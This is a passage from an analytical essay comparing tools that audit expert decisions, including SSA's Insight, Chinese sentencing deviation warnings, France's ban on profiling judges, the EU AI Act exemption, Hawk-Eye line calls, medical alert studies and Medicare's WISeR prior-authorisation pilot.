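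Insight is software that uses the text of a decision and data about the case to check for about 30 kinds of possible error. For example, a draft might describe a claimant as able to reach for things only occasionally, but refuse benefits because the claimant could work as an assembler. Insight can look up the job in the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, a government catalogue of what jobs require. If the job is listed as involving frequent reaching, the software reports a conflict.

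The standard here is a written rule or a requirement of consistency, not how often other judges grant benefits. This suits an agency whose judges' independence is legally protected, because a manager can more easily justify telling a judge that two statements conflict than that the judge refuses too many people.

Insight's flags go to the people working on the decision. At a hearing office, the drafter or judge can correct the problem before the claimant receives the decision. At the appeals level, staff can use Insight to review a decision a judge has already issued. The agency's 2023 inventory of its AI systems listed Insight as in operation at both levels and described its alerts as support for adjudicators, who make the decision themselves.

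Kurt Glaze, a lawyer at the agency, developed the software and describes it with Daniel Ho, Gerald Ray and Christine Tsang in *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication*, a chapter in the *Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*. Ray led the agency's appeals operation, so the account draws on inside knowledge but isn't an independent evaluation.

Evidence about Insight's effects is limited. The agency's own comparisons suggest that appeals staff who used it worked faster and had less work returned for correction. Those staff may have differed from the ones who didn't, so a randomised comparison of offices would be more convincing. Even if Insight did reduce returns, more claimants wouldn't necessarily get the right decision. In the example above, the drafter could remove the flag by naming a different job, without reconsidering whether the claimant can work.

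Rule-based audit tools also need updating whenever the rules change. In January 2025, the agency stopped requiring its judges to identify and resolve conflicts between the catalogue and the evidence of vocational experts, who advise on what jobs a claimant could do. Flagging these conflicts may still be useful, because the catalogue can reveal a careless choice of job, but a flag would no longer show that the judge had broken that requirement.

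### Deviation warnings in Chinese courts

Chinese courts have made consistency an official aim under the slogan "similar judgments in similar cases". In 2020 the Supreme People's Court told judges to search for similar cases in certain situations, such as when the law gives no clear rule or the case is going to the court's adjudication committee. Several courts have also introduced software that warns of a "deviation" when a draft judgment differs too much from earlier ones.

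According to published descriptions, the software extracts features from the case documents, such as the charge, the amount stolen and whether the defendant confessed. It then finds earlier cases with similar features and works out the usual range of sentences. If the sentence in the judge's draft falls too far outside that range, the software warns the judge. In some courts the warning also goes to the judge's superiors, who can ask for an explanation or send the case for discussion.

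Most of this information comes from courts, official media and the companies that sell the software. They seldom explain how the software measures similarity or how large a difference triggers a warning. They also don't usually report how many warnings led to a changed judgment, or whether the changes were improvements.

In a 2022 opinion on artificial intelligence, the Supreme People's Court listed deviation warnings among the uses it wants courts to develop. It also said that AI must not replace judges, that AI results are only for reference and that users may decline AI help. These limits may have less effect in practice when a judge's superior also receives the warning, because the judge still has to answer to the superior.

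Stern, Liebman and colleagues (2021), in *Automating Fairness?*, object that the data are incomplete and the algorithms often untested, and warn that the technology could weaken judges' authority. Chinese courts have put tens of millions of judgments online, but the collection has large gaps, so the "usual" sentence may reflect which judgments a court chose to publish. Judges who fear a warning may also move towards the average even when the facts justify a different result, and their judgments then become part of the norm for the next case.

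Two people who commit the same crime in similar circumstances shouldn't get very different sentences because they had different judges, and a large gap can be a sign of bribery or carelessness. A warning that a sentence is unusual is useful if it makes the judge give reasons for the sentence.

### Who receives the verdict

| Tool | Standard | When it checks | Who receives the flag |
|---|---|---|---|
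| Recon's reconsideration tool (planned) | The board's decisions in similar cases | After the hearing | Reviewers, oversight bodies or prisoners' lawyers |
| Insight | Written rules and consistency within the decision | On the draft, or during an appeal | The person drafting or reviewing the decision |
| Chinese deviation warnings | Earlier judgments in similar cases | On the draft | The judge and, in some courts, the judge's superiors |

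The Recon tool and the Chinese warnings use much the same statistics but would affect decision-makers differently. A prisoner's lawyer who receives a flag can use it to argue for a new decision, but has no power over the commissioner's career. A superior who receives a warning about a judge may well have power over that judge's career, so the judge has a reason to avoid flags as well as mistakes. A drafter who sees an Insight alert can correct an error privately, but the public then does not learn which judges make the most errors.

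Publishing results by judge helps outsiders find bias, but it also lets litigants look for a favourable judge and politicians put pressure on an unpopular one. France decided that these risks were serious enough to justify a criminal penalty.

### France's ban on profiling judges

Article 33 of France's justice reform law of 23 March 2019 opened court decisions to the public but restricted their use. Nobody may reuse the identity data of judges or court clerks with the purpose or effect of evaluating, analysing, comparing or predicting their actual or supposed professional practices. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of €300,000.

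The Constitutional Council upheld the provision two days before the law was enacted. It accepted that profiling could lead people to pressure judges or choose courts strategically, and that either could harm the working of the justice system.

The law still lets researchers study how French courts sentence a certain offence, or how results differ between regions, as long as they don't reuse judges' identities. But it bans the kind of comparison that has revealed most about individual decision-makers elsewhere. Rambachan and Ludwig tested New York's bail judges one at a time, and Hong needed to know which commissioner had heard each case, although the thesis conceals their names. A similar study of French judges would appear to break the law even if it were published without names, because the researcher would have used the names to compare the judges' practices.

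The ban protects judges from crude rankings, such as a list of refusal rates not adjusted for how hard each judge's cases are. But it also stops outsiders from doing the more careful work that could correct those rankings.

### The exemption in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, takes a less restrictive approach. It classes AI systems as high-risk if their intended use is listed in its third annex. The list includes systems that help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, and systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. Providers of high-risk systems must meet requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation and human oversight.

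Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. Point (c), one of four situations in which the exemption can apply, describes a kind of audit tool. The system must be intended to detect decision-making patterns or deviations from earlier patterns, and must not be meant to replace or influence, "without proper human review", an assessment that a human has already completed.

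One of the Act's recitals, which explain its aims, gives the example of a teacher's grading. A tool could learn the teacher's usual pattern and, after the grading is done, flag grades that depart from it as possible inconsistencies. The reasoning is that a tool carries less risk if a person has already made the assessment and someone properly reviews any flag.

The Recon tool would fit this description fairly well if a European parole authority adopted it, since it would examine completed decisions and leave any change to a human reviewer. A warning about a draft judgment is harder to classify. The judge has arguably completed an assessment by writing the draft, but the warning is meant to affect the final result, and a judge under pressure might change the sentence without proper review. Insight mostly compares drafts with written rules, so a tool like it would fit better under another of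 the four situations, the one for systems that improve the result of a completed human activity.

The Act's exemption does not cover systems that profile people, so a system in the annex that does this is always high-risk. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their health, behaviour, reliability or performance at work. An audit tool that predicts whether each prisoner will reoffend, and uses the prediction to judge the parole board, would almost certainly be profiling prisoners.

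It is less clear whether a tool that looks for deviations in one person's decisions is profiling that person. Checking a teacher's grades against the teacher's own pattern looks like evaluating performance at work, yet the recital gives it as an example of what the exemption covers. One way to reconcile the two is to distinguish flagging a particular grade from scoring the teacher. If an employer used the results to evaluate staff, the tool could also come under the annex's separate entry on monitoring and evaluating workers.

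Providers decide for themselves whether the exemption applies, but they must document their reasons before putting the system on the market and show them to the authorities on request. The Commission missed the Act's deadline of 2 February 2026 for publishing guidelines with practical examples.

Amendments that came into force in July 2026 also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The new date for systems in the annex is 2 December 2027. Until then, a court or benefits office can use a deviation detector without meeting the high-risk requirements, even if the exemption doesn't cover it. Data protection law and national rules such as France's still apply.

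## What can go wrong when experts are audited

France's ban rests on the assumption that comparison would put harmful pressure on judges, and the EU's exemption rests on the assumption that a person will review each flag properly. Both assumptions are about how people behave when someone checks their work. Some of the best measurements of how experts respond to a machine's checks come from professional tennis.

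### Experts may change how they err

In 2006, professional tennis began letting players challenge line calls. The Hawk-Eye system uses camera images to estimate where the ball bounced, with an average error of 3.6 mm according to its maker. Officials make the first call without seeing Hawk-Eye's result. If a player challenges the call and Hawk-Eye contradicts it, the stadium screen shows the mistake and the officials must reverse the call in public.

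Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, compared officials' first calls in 109 men's tennis matches without Hawk-Eye challenges and 589 with them. Hawk-Eye was already recording bounces at the earlier matches, and it records every ball whether or not anyone challenges the call, so the researchers could measure mistakes in both periods against the same standard.

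| Mistakes per 100 balls landing within 100 mm of the line | Without challenges | With challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Officials first called the ball in when it was out | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| Officials first called the ball out when it was in | 8.3 | 6.3 |
| Mistakes left after any corrections | 13.9 | 9.0 |

Officials' first calls were wrong 1.1 percentage points less often with challenges, after adjusting for differences between the matches, but this difference could be due to chance. Overall, officials didn't seem to take less care because a machine might catch their mistakes. But on serves that landed within 20 mm of the line, their error rate rose from 32% to about 39%.

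The mix of mistakes changed more than the total. For balls that landed less than 20 mm out, the chance that officials wrongly called them in rose by 8.6 points, from about 25%. For balls that landed less than 20 mm in, the chance of a wrong "out" call fell by 4.1 points. The rise is borderline statistically significant, and the fall could easily be chance. Comparing the two sides of the line and including balls up to 40 mm in gives stronger evidence. The gap between the changes on the two sides is then 14.5 points (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 25.9). When the analysis is limited to tournaments observed both with and without challenges, the gap shrinks to 10.2 points and could be chance.

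Almog and colleagues suggest that officials were avoiding wrong "out" calls because these are more awkward to correct. A wrong "out" call stops play, so if Hawk-Eye overturns it, the umpire must also decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players may dispute that decision too. If Hawk-Eye overturns an "in" call, the point is normally over and the challenger wins it.

A simple calculation shows how this could change the calls of an official whose eyesight stays the same. Suppose the official thinks there is a probability p that the ball was in. A wrong "out" call costs the official c₁ in trouble and embarrassment, and a wrong "in" call costs c₂. Calling the ball in is then the better choice when

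p > c₂ / (c₁ + c₂).

An official who minds both kinds of mistake equally calls a ball in if it seems more than 50% likely to have been in. If public correction makes a wrong "out" call twice as bad for the official, the threshold falls to 33%.

Officials' behaviour within matches fits this explanation. After Hawk-Eye overturned an "out" call, officials called more of the later close balls in, and the opposite shift after an overturned "in" call was weaker. A general fear of being overruled fits less well, because officials had moved towards the mistake that challenges corrected more often (34% of wrong "in" calls, compared with 22% of wrong "out" calls). But the researchers can't separate the effect of the awkward remedy from other causes, such as officials learning from the replays.

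If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the change in officials' behaviour made the system more useful. If the officials had kept making the same first calls as before, corrections would have left 10.2 mistakes per 100 close balls instead of 9.0. However, if a wrong "in" call is more than about four times as bad as a wrong "out" call, a forecast that ignores the change in behaviour overstates how useful the system is. Ratios like that are common in medicine, where a missed heart attack is far worse than an unnecessary test.

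The size of the tennis effect probably doesn't carry over to medicine. Hawk-Eye is almost always right, officials have little private information, and the correction is public and automatic. A doctor can reasonably dispute a flag, often sees it alone and can usually keep the original decision. Almog and colleagues also can't tell whether officials were responding to a machine or would have responded to any reviewer.

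Experts elsewhere may still favor whichever decision brings them less trouble. The German breast-screening software sends delayed alerts only to radiologists who call a scan normal, so a radiologist who disliked alerts could avoid them by calling more scans suspicious. The adjusted recall rate in that study didn't rise, which suggests that few did. California reviews parole grants more closely than refusals, which likewise gives commissioners a reason to refuse.

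An auditor can watch for such shifts by running the tool for a few months before anyone sees its flags. This provides a baseline for each kind of error, as Hawk-Eye's early recordings did. After the flags become visible, the auditor can count the two kinds of error separately and weight them by the harm they do. It should also help to check decisions in both directions and make corrections equally easy to handle in each.

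### Deferring to flags and ignoring them

Automation bias leads people to accept wrong flags because they don't check the machine's output enough. Alert fatigue, the tendency to dismiss alerts after seeing too many that were false or trivial, leads them to ignore correct ones. The overall share of flags that people accept doesn't reveal either problem, so the auditor has to measure acceptance separately for correct and wrong flags. In Nigeria, health workers followed helpful and unhelpful suggestions at almost the same rate, while in Kenya the main problem was that clinical officers did too little in response to good advice.

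*Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* warns that excessive alerts may make doctors reluctant to trust a tool. A more sensitive tool can therefore be less useful. Suppose a tool raises 100 alerts a week, 40 of them correct, and doctors act on 80% of the correct ones, fixing 32 errors. The hospital then makes the tool more sensitive, and it raises 400 alerts a week, 60 of them correct. If doctors grow tired of the alerts and act on only 40% of the correct ones, they fix 24 errors.

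Most experiments on automation bias concern advice that people receive while deciding. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. Those whose ChatGPT advice contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those whose advice did not. Because all the physicians had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it helped, but it didn't fully protect them from the errors.

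The preprint *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026) reports that 225 physicians made harmful choices at 49% of the decision points studied when an AI gave deliberately harmful advice, compared with 2% when it gave sound advice.

In an audit, the expert decides before seeing the machine's output, a protection that advice lacks. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which both physicians and laypeople deferred more to an AI's recommendation if they saw it before forming their own view. Deciding first doesn't remove the problem, however, since the Nigerian health workers had also written a plan before they saw the model's comments.

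Experts might also lose skill if they rely on a tool for long enough. Some clinics use software that marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel by colonoscopy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The study compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without the software in the three months before the centres introduced it and in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

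The doctors may have come to depend on the software and searched less carefully without it. But the study had no comparison group and covered only a few months, so a change in the patients or the season could also explain the fall.

A later trial didn't find the same effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. They measured how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm. For experienced doctors, the rates in the three phases were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. For less experienced doctors, they were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. Neither group's rate differed significantly between the first phase and the last.

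The two studies may be compatible. The uncertainty in the Norwegian result for experienced doctors allows for a fall of about 5 points, and the studies counted different growths. Together they give reason to worry about loss of skill, but they don't show that it usually happens. Both tested software that marks the image as the doctor looks, so they are weaker evidence about alerts that appear only after the doctor has made a finding.

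To check, hospitals can adapt the Norwegian design by switching the tool off for a set period at regular intervals and seeing whether doctors do as well as they did before they had it. Reliably detecting a fall as large as the Polish one would take about 820 procedures in each period, so a hospital would usually have to pool its doctors' results. The hospital could also have independent experts rate a random sample of the tool's flags, then compare how often doctors had accepted the good ones and the bad ones.

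### When the reviewer gains from saying no

Anyone who applies a standard has some discretion in unclear cases, and may use that discretion in their own interest. Medicare's WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) model shows how this could happen. Traditional Medicare rarely required doctors to get approval before treating a patient. Since January 2026, doctors in six states have had to either request approval in advance for certain treatments, including steroid injections for back pain, skin substitutes for wounds and implanted nerve stimulators, or have the claim reviewed before Medicare pays.

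Six private companies carry out these reviews, one in each state. They use AI to help compare each request with Medicare's existing coverage rules. In audit terms, the doctor has drafted a decision and the company checks it against a written rule.

The programme addresses a real problem. Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* reports that average spending per skin-substitute service rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024, according to KFF, a health policy organisation. A government inspector had also raised major concerns about fraud in these products.

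The companies' payments are the most disputed part of the design. *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a document from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, explains them. When a company refuses a request, it can earn a share of the treatment's average cost in the region. When it refuses a claim after treatment, it can earn a share of what Medicare would have paid. CMS then adjusts the payment for the company's accuracy and speed. The document describes no payment for an approval.

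Suppose a company earns v for each refusal that stands. If someone overturns a wrong refusal, the company gets nothing and bears a cost k, which includes the extra work and any penalty. If q is the chance that a wrong refusal is overturned, refusing wrongly is profitable on average whenever

q < v / (v + k).

If v is $300 and k is $100, for instance, wrong refusals are profitable unless more than 75% of them are overturned. These figures are invented, and a company might apply the rules honestly anyway. The calculation only shows that taking the payment back after an appeal may not be enough to remove the incentive, because patients and doctors won't challenge every wrong refusal.

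CMS has added several safeguards. A licensed clinician must confirm every refusal. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with another clinician, and the company pays to handle each resubmission. A company can earn only one payment per patient for a given treatment. CMS also audits the companies' decisions, and can cut their payments or remove them from the programme for poor work. These measures raise both q and k, but CMS would need to know how many wrong refusals go unchallenged to tell whether it has raised them enough.

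Critics doubt that the clinicians' confirmation offers much protection. They argue, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*, that busy reviewers will often defer to the AI and that doctors can't see how the companies' software evaluates a request. If reviewers do defer, this automation bias would let the AI's mistakes reach patients with a clinician's approval.

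The early documented problems are mostly delays and faults. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* describes a 65-year-old rancher in Oklahoma who drove two and a half hours each way for a back injection, only to learn that he needed approval first. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for CMS's records, which, according to TechTarget, show that CMS asked at least four of the six companies for information or a plan to correct problems within the first three months. *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program*, from HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the programme, reports that CMS later ordered the company in Washington state to file such a plan because it had missed its deadlines.

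*AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, a newsletter article, cites an estimate by federal and company officials that reviewers in Texas approved only 62% of requests at the first attempt. Some of the other 38% may have lacked a document, and others may have been for treatment that Medicare doesn't cover, so the estimate doesn't show that they were wrongly refused.

CMS replies that the programme doesn't change the coverage rules and that clinicians, not AI, recommend refusals. Abe Sutton, director of the CMS centre responsible, told reporters that the programme "aims to reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care". The House Appropriations Committee still voted in June to bar CMS from spending federal money on it, as National Law Review's *Is the WISeR Prior Authorization Pilot Dead or Alive?* (2026) reports.

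WISeR has reduced treatment. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six states in the programme with the rest of the country over its first six months. According to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026), they found that steroid injections in the spine fell by 15.0% and the other treatments covered by the programme fell by 19.5%. TechTarget reports that they saw no significant change in services that don't need approval, which makes the programme the likely cause.

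Neprash says they can't yet say whether the missing care was "wasteful or necessary". The fall may combine refusals of useless treatment, refusals of useful treatment, delays that pushed treatment past June, and patients or doctors who gave up. A company paid for refusals could produce the same 15% fall as one that accurately removed waste.

Outcomes could help separate these explanations, as they did in the heart-attack study. Researchers could check whether patients who were refused treatment had worse pain, more later surgery or more emergency visits than similar patients in other states. CMS could also pay the companies the same amount for every review, whatever the verdict. Independent clinicians could then judge a random sample of approvals and refusals without knowing which was which.

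### Can an audit erase its own evidence?

Neprash's question is hard to answer partly because nobody can observe how a patient would have done with a treatment they didn't get. This suggests a more general argument against audits. If experts conform to a tool, their later decisions contain less independent judgement. They also stop taking some of the actions that would have exposed the tool's mistakes, so these become harder to find as people trust the tool more.

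Suppose a tool estimates that a group of 1,000 patients a year has a 1% risk of a blocked artery, when the real risk is 6%. Without the tool's advice, doctors test 100 of them, more or less at random, and find about 6 blockages, which is enough to show that the estimate is wrong. If the tool flags these tests as wasteful and doctors cancel nine out of ten, they run only 10 tests, and there is a 54% chance that all of them are negative. If the hospital then retrains the tool on that year's results, the new version may well repeat the mistake with more confidence.

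Several methods for checking experts would have nothing to compare if everyone followed the tool. Alur and colleagues' pairing test needs experts to have made different decisions about people with the same record, and Rambachan's test needs a lenient judge who released people whom others would detain. A tool based on usual practice would be affected most, because its new standard would consist largely of its own earlier verdicts.

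A tool's mistakes go undetected when they discourage the action that would have produced the evidence. If the tool instead overestimates a group's risk and doctors test more as a result, the negative results soon reveal the error. A tool that mainly leads doctors to do less, as WISeR does, is therefore more prone to undetected mistakes than one that mainly identifies patients they missed.

Evidence can also remain available if the outcome doesn't depend on the decision. Hawk-Eye records where every ball lands, whatever the official calls. In breast screening, some missed cancers will show up later even if the radiologist rejected the alert. In the example, about 60 of the 1,000 patients have a blockage, and some would later have heart attacks, which the hospital could record if it kept track of them. But waiting for that to happen is a slow and harmful way to learn.

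The German radiologists often rejected alerts and the Kenyan clinical officers seldom followed them fully, so experts still disagreed with the tools a good deal. But the Kenyan officers' first drafts triggered fewer red alerts as the study went on, so a tool may influence even the judgements people make before they see a flag. These studies were too short to show whether independent judgement would decline over several years, so that danger is plausible but not established.

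The hospital could protect itself by withholding flags at random from some cases. The tool would still record these flags, but the doctor wouldn't see them. In the table, doctors test 10% of the example patients when they see no flag and 1% when they see one.

| Share of patients whose flags the hospital withholds | Tests per year | Chance that no test finds a blockage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 54% |
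| 10% | 19 | 31% |
| 20% | 28 | 18% |
| 50% | 55 | 3% |
| All | 100 | 0.2% |

Withholding a small random share of flags is much better than withholding none, but it may take several years to expose a mistake in a group of this size. The hospital would also lose the benefit of any correct flags it withheld. It could reasonably withhold flags about possible waste while always showing warnings of immediate danger.

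The unflagged cases need to be selected at random. If doctors choose them, as the German radiologists could by choosing whether to use the software, the results will be misleading. Doctors who work with the tool every day may also apply habits they learned from it to the unflagged cases. The hospital could reduce this effect by withholding all flags from some doctors for a time, as the Kenyan trial did, or by asking an outside doctor to judge some patients.

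Saving each expert's first decision, as the Nigerian researchers did, is cheaper but preserves less information. If an expert cancels a test after seeing the flag, the record still shows what the expert thought beforehand, but not what the test would have found.

Random reviews of decisions that the tool passed, like those Bell and colleagues proposed for parole, can reveal errors the tool overlooks. A hospital therefore needs them even if its doctors still think for themselves.

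### How these failures compare with those of imitation

Imitation has its own failures. Most importantly, a model copies any bias its experts share. The table compares the main failures of auditing and imitation.

| Failure | Who bears the harm | Why it is easy to miss | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An imitation model copies a shared mistake | Everyone in the group the experts misjudge | The model agrees with the experts | Compare its choices with outcomes that don't depend on the experts |
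| An imitation model lacks what an expert would notice | People whose records leave out something important | The record shows nothing unusual | Have experts examine a random sample of cases |
| Audited experts shift to another kind of error | People harmed by that kind of error | The total number of errors may not change | Count each kind before and after the audit begins |
| Experts accept wrong flags or ignore correct ones | The person whose case it is | The overall acceptance rate looks reasonable | Measure acceptance of correct and wrong flags separately |
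| The reviewer profits from one verdict | People wrongly refused, or taxpayers if approvals pay | Appeals cover only the cases someone challenges | Have independent experts judge random approvals and refusals |
| Conformity hides the tool's mistakes | Future patients or defendants | Few contrary decisions remain | Withhold some flags at random and follow up the outcomes |

When an audit tool wrongly flags a good decision, the mistake is easier to notice than most of these failures, because the flag goes to an expert who knows the case and has already formed a view. If the expert checks the flag and rejects it, they lose a little time. When an imitation model acts alone and makes a wrong choice, nobody who could object sees it, except perhaps the patient. But when an audit tool fails to flag a bad decision, the mistake is just as hard to notice as the imitation model's, and the lack of a flag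 may even reassure the expert.

Both auditing experts and imitating them can spread a mistake widely. A doctor who neglects one kind of patient harms only the patients that doctor sees, but a model trained to imitate many such doctors can repeat the neglect at every hospital that uses it. An audit tool with a bad standard can cause harm just as widely if experts obey it. Experts can limit the harm by overruling bad flags, provided that they have time to check them and aren't penalized for disagreeing.

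Imitation can also eliminate the evidence needed to correct it, and may do so faster. Once a model makes all the decisions of a certain kind, there are no new expert decisions for it to learn from or be compared with. A hospital that replaced its doctors' testing decisions with an imitation model would therefore need to still let doctors decide a random share of cases, and to test some patients the model would have sent home.
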